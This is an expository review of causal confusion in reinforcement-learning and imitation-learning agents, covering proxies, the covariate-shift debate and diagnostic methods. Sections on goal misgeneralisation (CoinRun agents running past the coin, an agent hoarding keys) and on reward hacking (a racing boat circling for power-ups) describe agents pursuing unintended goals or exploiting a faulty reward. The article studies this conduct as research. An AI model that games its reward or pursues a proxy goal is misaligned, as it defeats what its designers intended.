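# Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Its Diagnosis by Explanation Methods

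## What causal confusion is, and what an explanation can say about it

Causal confusion is a fault that machine-learned decision-makers can pick up in training. The system learns to act on a feature of its surroundings that merely accompanied the right action, and it goes wrong when the two no longer occur together. The standard example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which two neural networks of identical design learn to drive by copying a human from camera images. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the human's braking well on recorded drives, but only the network with the covered dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake only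 when the brake light is on.

The light predicts braking, even though braking turns it on, because a driver who brakes keeps the pedal down for a while. Suppose a stop lasts three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second. The light is off in the first of those thirty frames and on in the other twenty-nine, while the driver is still braking. A rule that brakes only when the light is on therefore gets almost every recorded frame right, but it gets the frame in which a pedestrian steps into the road wrong. A network that drives by this rule never begins to brake, so the light never comes on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as the common cause of the braking and the light.

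### Agents, policies and interventions

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, now usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. The imaginary car learned by behavioural cloning instead, which uses a record of what an expert saw and did and no reward.

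Researchers use structural causal models to define what it means for one thing to determine another. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as having one equation for each variable of interest, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and some outside noise. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x. Whatever X causes still responds to it, but X no longer depends on its former causes. The paper uses scurvy to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening, since the health of sailors who happened to eat fruit can differ from the health of a crew who all had to eat it. Similarly, a lit brake light is evidence that the driver is braking, but not for someone who has just wired it to stay lit.

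### Two questions about one decision

The task causes are the features that determine the right action in a task, and the agent's decision basis is the set of features that determine the action its policy takes. The same intervention can probe both. Suppose we hold the road fixed and force the light on or off. De Haan and colleagues point out that the human expert would brake no differently, so the light is not a cause of the expert's braking. The confused network, however, would change its braking when the light changed.

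That test uses the expert's actions as the standard for correct behavior, which is valid only to the extent that the expert drives well. When the task has a reward, the reward determines which action was right.

Causal confusion is a harmful mismatch between the two answers. The policy relies on a proxy, a feature that accompanied a task cause in training but does not itself determine the right action, and the agent therefore does worse in some situation it may face. De Haan and colleagues called this "causal misidentification" and defined it for cloned policies, which fail by mistaking the causes of the expert's actions. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, showed that it also occurs when an agent learns from reward and gathers its own experience. The definition covers only harmful mismatches because people also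 use context to make decisions, as *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, points out, and a proxy that never fails does not hurt performance.

### A toy problem

A small example shows the size of the mismatch. At each decision, the agent sees two binary features, C and S. C, the task cause, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is 1 if the action equals C and 0 otherwise. S, the proxy, equals C with probability q. A policy that copies C earns 1 per decision, while a policy that copies S earns q on average. If a coin flip sets S instead, S no longer depends on C. The policy that copies C still earns 1, but the one that copies S now earns 0.5 on average.

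| Average reward per decision | Training | S randomised | S reversed (always the opposite of C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy copies C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy copies S | q | 0.5 | 0 |
| Policy guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With q at 0.95, training favours C over S by only 0.05 per decision. With q at 0.99, the chance that C and S never disagree in a hundred training decisions is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. At q = 1, the two policies act alike in every state that training can produce, so training return cannot distinguish them. Good performance is therefore weak evidence about what the agent bases its decisions on. *AttributionLab* (2023), a test bed for explanation methods, addresses the same difficulty by constructing the network by hand as well as the data, because a network can get everything right on a carefully built dataset without having learned the intended features.

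Average error also understates how badly a policy can fail on some groups of cases. At q = 0.95, the policy that copies S errs in 5% of all training cases, but in every case where S and C differ. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents that learned to call a web search whenever a certain formatting cue appeared, even in a maths question. It measures reliance on the cue by the gap between worst-group and average error. For the policy that copies S, that gap is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

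### Why an explanation answers only one of the questions

Suppose a method examines the policy that copies S and correctly reports that the action depends only on S. This report is not enough to determine whether the policy is at fault. The policy is at fault in the problem above, but it would be perfect if we changed only the reward, so that matching S is rewarded. It would still be the same function and receive the same states, so a method that uses only the policy and those states must give the same report in both cases.

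Telling proxies from causes requires knowledge of the task. That knowledge can come from a reward function, an expert, or an environment in which S and C disagree and relying on the wrong one lowers the return. Often it comes from the person looking at the explanation, who knows what brake lights are for and sees immediately that the network is using them wrongly. This works for driving, but in a task that people understand poorly, it's much less clear that anyone could tell the proxies from the causes, even with a correct list of the features the network uses.

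Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) drew a related distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* for Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among the inputs. A loan applicant whom a bank has turned down needs to know what the bank's model uses, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response uses a model to learn about the patients. These purposes call for different calculations. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality without giving it body mass index. The calculation based on observed correlations still gave body mass index credit, because it is correlated with inputs the model used, while the calculation based on intervention gave it none.

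So an explanation can be wrong even about the policy. The policy that copies C and ignores S chooses action 1 with probability q among training cases with S = 1. If q is 0.95, the policy appears to rely heavily on S. But intervening on S has no effect, since the probability of action 1 is 0.5 under both do(S = 1) and do(S = 0). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and these associations have a causal meaning only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

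### Spurious relative to what

In statistics a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but that definition is too broad for the purpose here. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The tidal range and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else by "spurious". Bell and Wang classified 287 papers and found that 44% were concerned with correlations that fail to generalise to new data, 36% with correlations irrelevant to the task, and only 4% with causation.

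Any given correlation breaks in some possible distribution, so requiring an agent to generalise to all of them would, as Bell and Wang observe, make every correlation spurious. A correlation can therefore be called spurious only relative to a set of environments. Copying S is harmless if S equals C in every environment the agent will ever meet, but ruinous if the set includes one where S is reversed. The reward rule must also stay fixed across the set, because otherwise a change in what the task rewards would make even C count as spurious. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and learns to link a blue sky with safety. How serious that fault is depends largely on where the car will drive.

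### Incapacity, wrong goals and wrong rewards

An agent can fail in a new environment because it can no longer act sensibly there, rather than because it is causally confused. The agent's return may not distinguish these two failures. If S is randomised, a confused policy that copies S and a policy that guesses both earn 0.5. Reversing S separates them, because the confused policy then earns 0 while the guessing policy still earns 0.5.

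In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that failed in two ways. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world, and in training it had an expert partner to follow. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new partner past every obstacle. It could observe its own past rewards, but it kept following despite repeated penalties and scored worse than it would have by acting at random.

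That second failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal. The best-known case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is a game-playing agent that runs past the coin it was meant to collect. Under the paper's formal test, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent gets low reward in the new environment and its behaviour fits the model of an agent optimising some reward better than the model of an unoptimised device. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task.

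Goal misgeneralization only partly overlaps with causal confusion. The sphere agent is a case of both, because it followed its partner's path as a proxy for the correct order. The car that never brakes is causally confused, but it is hard to name a goal it pursues. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained on short episodes, with monsters almost always nearby, kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. It had failed to account for whether monsters were present, which matters to the task but hardly varied in training. This is not quite the same as following a proxy.

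In reward hacking, the reward favors the wrong behavior. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. The paper calls a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. (It uses "proxy" to mean the faulty reward function, not a feature.) Suppose that in the toy problem the designer wants actions that match C but writes a reward function that rewards matching S. Under the intended reward, the policy that copies C earns 1 and the policy that copies S earns q. Under the written reward these values are swapped, so the pair is hackable for any q below 1. Training will then produce a policy that copies S. A causally confused agent computes the same function, and an explanation would look the same for both. The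 remedies differ, though, because breaking the link between S and C during training helps a confused agent but would only strengthen the policy's reliance on S under the written reward.

The terminology is not settled. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking, which obscures whether the reward was correct.

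### When the same feature is both cause and proxy

Unlike the features discussed so far, a feature can also have different roles in different situations. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a medical system that decides who needs urgent care and has learned that arm pain goes with heart attacks. The pain is a side effect of a heart attack and should not affect the decision for a heart attack patient, but it is an important factor in choosing treatment for an injured arm. The confused system sends someone with a minor arm injury to emergency care.

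Knowing that an agent uses arm pain therefore doesn't tell us whether it is confused unless we also know in which states it does so. Gajcin and Dusparic note that de Haan and colleagues assumed a single set of causes for the whole episode, which excludes cases where the causes change from state to state. A list of the features an agent uses can also miss the confusion. For the patient with the injured arm, a good policy and the confused one both depend on arm pain but respond to it differently. For the heart-attack patient, the two policies may depend on different features, because removing the pain wouldn't change the right action but might change the confused system's action.

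### Kinds of explanation method

Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers. Of the 54 that explain single actions by the importance of features, 32 use saliency maps and only five construct counterfactual states. The main approaches that bear on causal confusion, some of them from outside that survey, are these:

- Tests in changed environments run the policy where a training correlation no longer holds and record what it does and earns.
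- Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most affect the policy's output, and feature attribution gives each input a score.
- Counterfactual explanations look for a state close to the real one in which the agent would have acted differently. Related methods use causal models to show what an action is expected to bring about.
- Concept policies must decide from named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, so that a person can read the rule.
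- Feature-by-feature intervention forces one feature at a time to a new value and watches the agent's behaviour.
- Study of the network's internals looks for the features that the network has formed for itself and edits them.
- Stated reasons are the agent's own account, in words, of why it acted.

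## How copying an expert teaches the wrong cause

The brake light is one case of a problem that can arise in almost any recorded demonstration, because an expert's actions affect what the expert sees next. De Haan and colleagues draw this as a causal graph in which the previous state and the previous action influence every feature of the present state. Some of these features determine the expert's next action. The rest, which they call nuisance variables, have no effect on that action but correlate with it because the previous state and action also influence the features that determine it. A shared cause like this is called a confounder.

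The proxy a network is most likely to learn is usually the expert's last action, since experts rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. Like the brake light rule, a rule that repeats the last action is right in almost every recorded frame but wrong when the driver reacts to something. A network can learn this rule even if the last action is not an input, because the car's speed or a few earlier frames carry nearly the same information.

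Engineers normally check a trained model by measuring its error on data held out from training. For a cloned policy, this data consists of more recordings of the same expert. The expert's last action still predicts the next one in these recordings, so a policy that has learned to repeat the last action scores as well as it did in training. On the road, however, the last action is its own, so the policy just continues whatever it did first.

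### More information, worse play

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained two policies per task, with identical networks and demonstrations. One policy also received the previous action, as an extra number in the first two tasks and as a digit drawn on the screen in the games. The other policy received random noise in place of the extra number in the first two tasks, and the unaltered images in the games.

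All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. With more demonstrations, the policies that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's score, while those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the policy whose input included the digit had the lower validation loss but played worse.

The researchers deliberately added the nuisance feature to these tasks. For a more natural case, they reproduce figures from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Dequan Wang and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's own recent path as input and the other did not. Perplexity here measures how badly a policy predicts held-out demonstrations, so lower is better.

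| | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove little more than half as far as the one without history. The collision counts varied a lot (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), so the difference in collisions is weak evidence by itself. The better held-out score makes ordinary overfitting an unlikely explanation. These results are only symptoms, however, and confirming that the car was following its own past path would require altering that path in the input and checking whether the driving changed.

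### Why the recordings cannot settle it

De Haan and colleagues tested on MountainCar whether statistics alone can identify the nuisance variables. If the previous state and action are the confounder, then once we know them, a true cause should still help predict the expert's action, and a nuisance variable should not. The test used mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

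The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. After conditioning on the previous state and action, the causes fell to 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the nuisance variable to a slightly higher 0.027, so the test would reject all three. It fails because MountainCar's physics is deterministic. The previous state and action fix the present position and velocity exactly, so these add no information, even though the expert acts on them. The same is true of anything in view that never changes, such as a fixed goal. De Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the causes in such tasks requires intervention.

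### A search over masks

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, they train one network to imitate the expert from many different subsets of the features. A mask G is a list of ones and zeros, one for each of the n features, and the policy for that mask is

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where X ⊙ G sets the hidden features to zero. The network f also receives G itself, so it can tell a hidden feature from one whose value happens to be zero. Training draws masks at random and adjusts f to predict the expert's action from whatever remains visible. The result is a single network containing 2ⁿ policies, one for each guess about which features matter.

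The second stage looks for the best guess. When the task provides a return, the search runs as follows:

1. Give every feature a weight of zero, so that all masks are equally likely.
2. Draw a mask, play one episode with its policy and record the return.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the returns so far from the masks, and use its coefficients as the new weights.
4. Draw the next mask with probability proportional to exp(w · G), which favours features that went with high returns, and repeat.
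5. At the end, keep the features with positive weights.

With 30 features there are about a billion masks, but the regression estimates only one weight per feature and a constant. The drawback is that it assumes the features' contributions are additive.

The other version of the search relies on an expert's answers instead of the return. It collects states by running the mixture of policies, picks those where the masked policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and scores each mask by how well its policy matches the answers. Both versions therefore use task knowledge from outside the policy. They look for the features a policy *should* use and don't explain what the original confused network was doing.

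On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by returns kept the true causes, dropped the previous action and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. The search by expert queries found the same causes. DAgger, an older algorithm in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The search by returns also helped in all three Atari games, but expert queries were ineffective there. De Haan and colleagues attribute this failure to the fact that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

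A single pixel is not a useful feature, so for the games they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the frame from it. Pong needed 30 numbers. To see what the search had chosen, they encoded a frame, replaced the numbers that the mask hid with random values, and decoded the result. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the digit changed or became unreadable. When they hid equally many numbers chosen at random, the ball and paddles changed. Anyone who knows Pong can see from the pictures that the search found the right features.

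The method needs disentangled features, meaning that each number describes one thing. De Haan and colleagues showed this by applying a random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, so each new input mixed position, velocity and the previous action. No mask could then remove the previous action without damaging the other two. The score is minus the number of steps taken. With the rotation, it was −145 instead of −137 after 30 episodes of search by returns, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries. They give no spread for these figures. The eight-step difference is small, but the 25-step difference with expert queries is harder to attribute to chance.

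### Is it confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that this failure is not a causal problem. A confounder distorts what a learner infers only if the learner can't see it, and they say every variable was visible in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. So P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s), which means that forcing the state to a value would produce the same expert actions as observing that value. A flexible enough network with unlimited data covering every situation would therefore recover the expert's policy by plain cloning.

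One explanation for why cloned policies fail is covariate shift, meaning that the inputs in deployment are distributed differently from those in training. A policy's actions affect its later inputs, so a small mistake takes it to a state the expert rarely visited, where it makes more mistakes. If a cloned policy errs at a rate ε on expert data, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε. With DAgger, the figure is Tε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and an episode of 1,000 steps, the bound with DAgger is one mistake. The bound for the cloned policy is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because the episode has only 1,000 steps.

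Spencer and colleagues also cloned experts on standard benchmarks with long training runs and found that adding the previous action as an input often did little harm. MountainCar scored −105.4 with it and −107.8 without, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 4,338 with it and 4,388 without. The walking robot Walker2d dropped from 5,349 to 4,451 when the previous action was added, though its scores varied widely. Spencer and colleagues also say they got reasonable results when they repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimisation. But their published comparison with the previous action includes neither Hopper nor any Atari game, so it doesn't test the settings where the failures were clearest.

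The two sides disagree less about what the policy does than about why. Spencer and colleagues themselves write that the learner comes to rely on features that strongly predict the expert's decisions but shift in deployment, and such features are proxies. Their guarantee also requires demonstrations that cover every situation, including those in which the proxy and the task cause imply different actions. Competent drivers seldom record situations in which the right action differs from the last one, such as when the driver has failed to brake for two seconds while a pedestrian stood in the road.

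*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) separates two easily confused questions: how the expert would act if we intervened to set the state, and how the learned policy would behave in an environment that differs from the training one. Spencer and colleagues answer the first well for fully observable tasks. The second remains open for any policy learned from limited data.

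Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), another imitation method, lets the learner act in the environment and rewards it when a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. The learner's training data therefore includes the effects of its own actions, and de Haan and colleagues found that it did about equally well on Hopper with or without the previous action. Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, instead changed the conditions between training and testing. When the previous action was the nuisance variable, GAIL's average return fell from 3,506 to 579 on Hopper and from 3,847 to 2,052 on Walker2d. This suggests that practice in the environment protects against the feedback loops that occur there, but not against correlations that hold in training and change in testing. Their method, which uses the learned reward to plan before each action,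 recovered part of the drop on Hopper (1,717) and all of it on Walker2d (3,891).

More data may not always help, even in principle. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot with a base policy and a second network that learns corrections from a human operator. The second network's correct output is the operator's action minus the base action, and the base action is also one of its inputs. The network can therefore reproduce that part of the answer exactly by copying the input, and adding demonstrations doesn't make this shortcut any less accurate. The paper describes this whole family of failures, under either name, as an unsolved hazard of imitation learning.

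### When the expert sees more than the learner

Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with infinite data. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which drones film a highway from above. The recordings contain the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also used. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver always earns a reward of 1. The positions and speeds carry no information about the light, and the driver's action looks random without it. A learner that sees only the positions and speeds and reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly therefore chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average, and no other policy with the same inputs would do better. This learner is missing a task cause but has not picked up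 a proxy, so it is not causally confused in the sense used here.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that cloning matches the expert's reward if the learner sees every direct cause of the expert's action and no hidden factor influences both that action and another variable in the model. Spencer and colleagues cite this result to support their own position.

An agent's own actions can also become a proxy for a fact hidden from it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) considers a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model trained on the expert's play correctly learns that a pull of arm 3 is evidence that arm 3 is best. It multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the pull pays nothing, the model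 multiplies the odds by a further 0.25/0.75, or one third.

Now suppose the model plays for itself, happens to pull arm 3, and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, its odds that arm 3 is best double (6 × 1/3 = 2), so it becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing on it. The correct calculation treats the pull as an intervention, do(A = 3), which carries no information about the best arm, so only the loss counts and the odds drop to a third of their previous value. In the three sample runs of each method that Ortega and colleagues show, the model that took its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm twice, while the model that treated them as interventions found the best arm every time. Three runs only illustrate the bias, but it follows from the arithmetic and remains however much expert data the model has.

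Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, connect this case to the dispute over covariate shift. They simulated a similar five-armed problem and found that learners trained only on recordings could pick an arm at random and repeat it, still succeeding only one time in five after 2,000 steps of feedback. A slight change in the noise could determine whether this happened. Learners that trained on their own behaviour matched the expert wherever the problem was solvable. In simulated robot control, a longer history helped these learners but hurt those trained only on recordings. The history contains clues to what the expert knew, but also the learner's own past actions, which a cloned policy misinterprets.

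### Remedies for imitation

Removing the proxy from the input works for a dashboard light, but less well for the last action, which many other inputs also reveal. *Aero-VPA* (2026), which trains a controller for fast drone flight, reports that its policy copied the last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy switched to the drone's measured velocity, which carries much the same information.

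Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose which features to mask without using a reward or querying the expert further. They randomize the starting state of each demonstration and record what the expert does. They then mask an observed feature if no part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's actions soon afterwards. Under their assumptions, which include disentangled features and an expert who isn't influenced by irrelevant ones, this never masks a true cause, though it may leave some nuisance variables in. They demonstrated the method on simple control tasks.

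Human gaze is another source of information about causes. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked people's eyes during 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games. They then trained policies with an extra penalty that pushed the network's visual activity towards where the players had looked. This raised scores over plain cloning by an average of 13.0% in the ordinary games and 27.1% when the previous action was drawn on the screen as a digit. The larger gain suggests that the penalty reduces reliance on the digit, but the digit still lowered scores substantially. In Q\*bert, adding it cut plain cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597 and the gaze-trained policy's from 9,306 to 5,840.

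Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for proxies spread over time, such as an action that the network infers from earlier frames. Such a proxy has no single location on the screen that the network could learn to ignore. They also offer the network's activity map as an explanation of its decisions. But they trained that map to resemble human gaze, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the policy decides as a human would.

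When the confounder is hidden, researchers need stronger assumptions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate facts that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees, and use earlier parts of the trajectory to correct for the noise. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, start from a causal diagram of the task. In one of their tests, a four-legged robot crosses a maze while an unobserved wind disturbs both its movement and its compass. A cloned policy learns to turn at a certain compass reading, and walks into walls when the wind changes. Methods that ignored the causal structure had success rates near zero, while the new methods averaged 90% of the expert's success rate across all the tasks.

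Tagor and colleagues also ran plain cloning on only the features selected using their diagram, which left out the compass. It reached 88.9% of the expert's performance in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one, and 30.8% in an even longer task with a humanoid robot. They attribute the decline to small errors that compound, as Spencer and colleagues would predict. A cloned policy can therefore fail badly in deployment without relying on a proxy.

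## How learning from reward teaches the wrong cause

Cloned policies fail partly because their training doesn't include the results of their own actions. Learning from reward does include them, so an agent that braked only when the brake light was on would soon hit something and lose reward, and training would change its policy. Trial and error works well against proxies that fail as soon as the agent relies on them, but much less well against proxies that earn reward.

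In the toy problem at q = 0.98, an agent that copies S earns 0.02 less reward per decision than one that copies C. S and C first disagree after 50 decisions on average, and until then copying either one produces the same actions and rewards. Only 2% of the agent's experience therefore provides evidence against S. At q = 1 none of it does, and what the network learns depends on factors the designer may never have considered, such as which feature is easier to pick out of an image.

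### A policy that works stops meeting counterexamples

The toy problem is easier than most tasks in one respect, because contradictions between S and C occur at the same rate whatever the agent does. In most tasks, the agent's actions determine which states it sees. Suppose S and C disagree only in a side room, five steps off the agent's usual route, and the agent already earns full reward on that route. Agents commonly explore by acting at random some fraction of the time. If there are two actions and the agent picks one at random on 10% of steps, it departs from its usual action on 5% of all steps. Reaching the side room takes five departures in a row, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. Designers also tend to reduce the fraction of random actions as the policy improves, which makes visits to the room even rarer.

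Lyle and colleagues found that when exploration is insufficient, many reinforcement learning algorithms become causally confused, including some with PAC-MDP guarantees. An agent with such a guarantee will, with high probability, act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. But the guarantee concerns the return in the environment where the agent learns, where relying on a proxy for the true cause may be good enough.

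Their remedy is an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting on the environment, and it avoided confusion better than existing methods on a range of tasks. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) had proposed a similar approach a year earlier in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*. Their agent earns reward for interventions that expose errors in a causal model of its environment. Such an agent would have an incentive to visit the side room in the example above, even though the task gives no extra reward there. The approach needs an environment where the agent can experiment without serious harm, which rules out, for example, braking at random in a car on a public road.

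### When the data are fixed

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, so it can't collect new counterexamples. But the record may already contain some, and training can use them more often. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* with conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return that would follow each action and penalises departures from the recorded behaviour.

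They trained several networks at once and scored each recorded step by how much the networks disagreed about an action's advantage, which is its estimated value minus the average over the available actions. Raw values were unsuitable because two networks' values can differ by a constant and still lead to the same actions. They then trained more often on steps with high scores, hoping that the networks would agree on the common cases and disagree on the rare ones that expose a proxy. Another version scored steps by prediction error instead.

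One of the three benchmarks, Traffic-World, closely resembles the toy problem at q = 0.98. The agent queues behind other cars at a traffic light, and a tile in the corner of the grid flashes yellow whenever the car in front has stopped. Following the tile alone gives the right action on 98% of the recorded steps. Only a couple of the 7,000 episodes show the agent at the head of the queue when the light turns red. Gupta and colleagues tested the agents on cases that separate the tile from the light, such as a clear road with a red light and no flashing tile. With uniform sampling, agents that saw the tile needed four times as many training steps as agents without it to reach the same solution. Active sampling closed most of that gap, though results from the version based on prediction error varied a lot between runs.

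The second benchmark was a maze game whose training data held 6,000 episodes with the goal in the top-right corner and 200 with the goal in a random place. On mazes with random goals, active sampling matched uniform sampling's best score in half the training steps, but both ended at about the same level. The faster learning could still matter in practice. If the test mazes had followed the same mix as the training data, the reward would have levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps, and a developer who stopped there would have kept an agent that was still confused about where the goal was.

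The researchers drew the previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues did, in 20 Atari games. Only a few games produced the confusion, and the researchers chose Enduro, a racing game, because it did so consistently. Active sampling also raised the final score in Enduro, by about 40%. Agents trained by active sampling on 70% of the Enduro data still beat agents trained by uniform sampling on all of it, which suggests that collecting more data with the same skew is a poor remedy.

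The order of presentation could help only because all three records contained counterexamples. Noise is another difficulty, since a step with an unpredictable reward will always have a high prediction error. Gupta and colleagues left noisy rewards and transitions to future work.

### The coin at the end of the level

Exploration does not help either when the proxy holds in every state of the training environment. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles that kill on contact. The only reward is for reaching a coin at the far right. Going for the coin and going for the right-hand end therefore earn the same reward in every level, as copying C and copying S do at q = 1.

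Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, mostly ignoring the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. The trained agents missed the coin less often than that, which suggests that it had some influence on them.

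In a later replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels in which the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% collected by a policy that only runs and jumps to the right. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their examples, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall for the rest of the episode while the coin is in view behind the agent.

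This behaviour fits the proxy "go right", but the agents might instead have been heading for the end wall, since the coin always lay next to it. To separate the two proxies, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agents reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so they were following the direction rather than seeking the wall.

The same agent was trained with two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just left of the wall, and on 950 test images, the presence of a coin did not discernibly change the estimate. The actor and critic had learned different proxies from the same reward, even though they shared most of their network. Examining such an agent's value estimates may therefore give the wrong explanation of its actions.

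#### How much variation is enough

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. Even 2% covers many episodes. Each episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 episodes, including at least 4,000 in which running right may miss the reward. Shah and colleagues found that agents coped with coins anywhere in the level even when training had spread the coin over only the rightmost 20%.

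In a less encouraging maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained with a piece of cheese in the top-right corner ran to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. By then, going to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy even in training. There is evidently no general figure for how much variation is needed to stop an agent from relying on a proxy.

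Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the true goal, either because the proxies use simpler features or because they occur more often than the reward. Their game with keys and chests illustrates the second case. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though it needed only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

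Sometimes the training data don't determine which behavior would be a mistake. Agents that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line later chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted them to find lines or yellow things, and the training reward is consistent with both.

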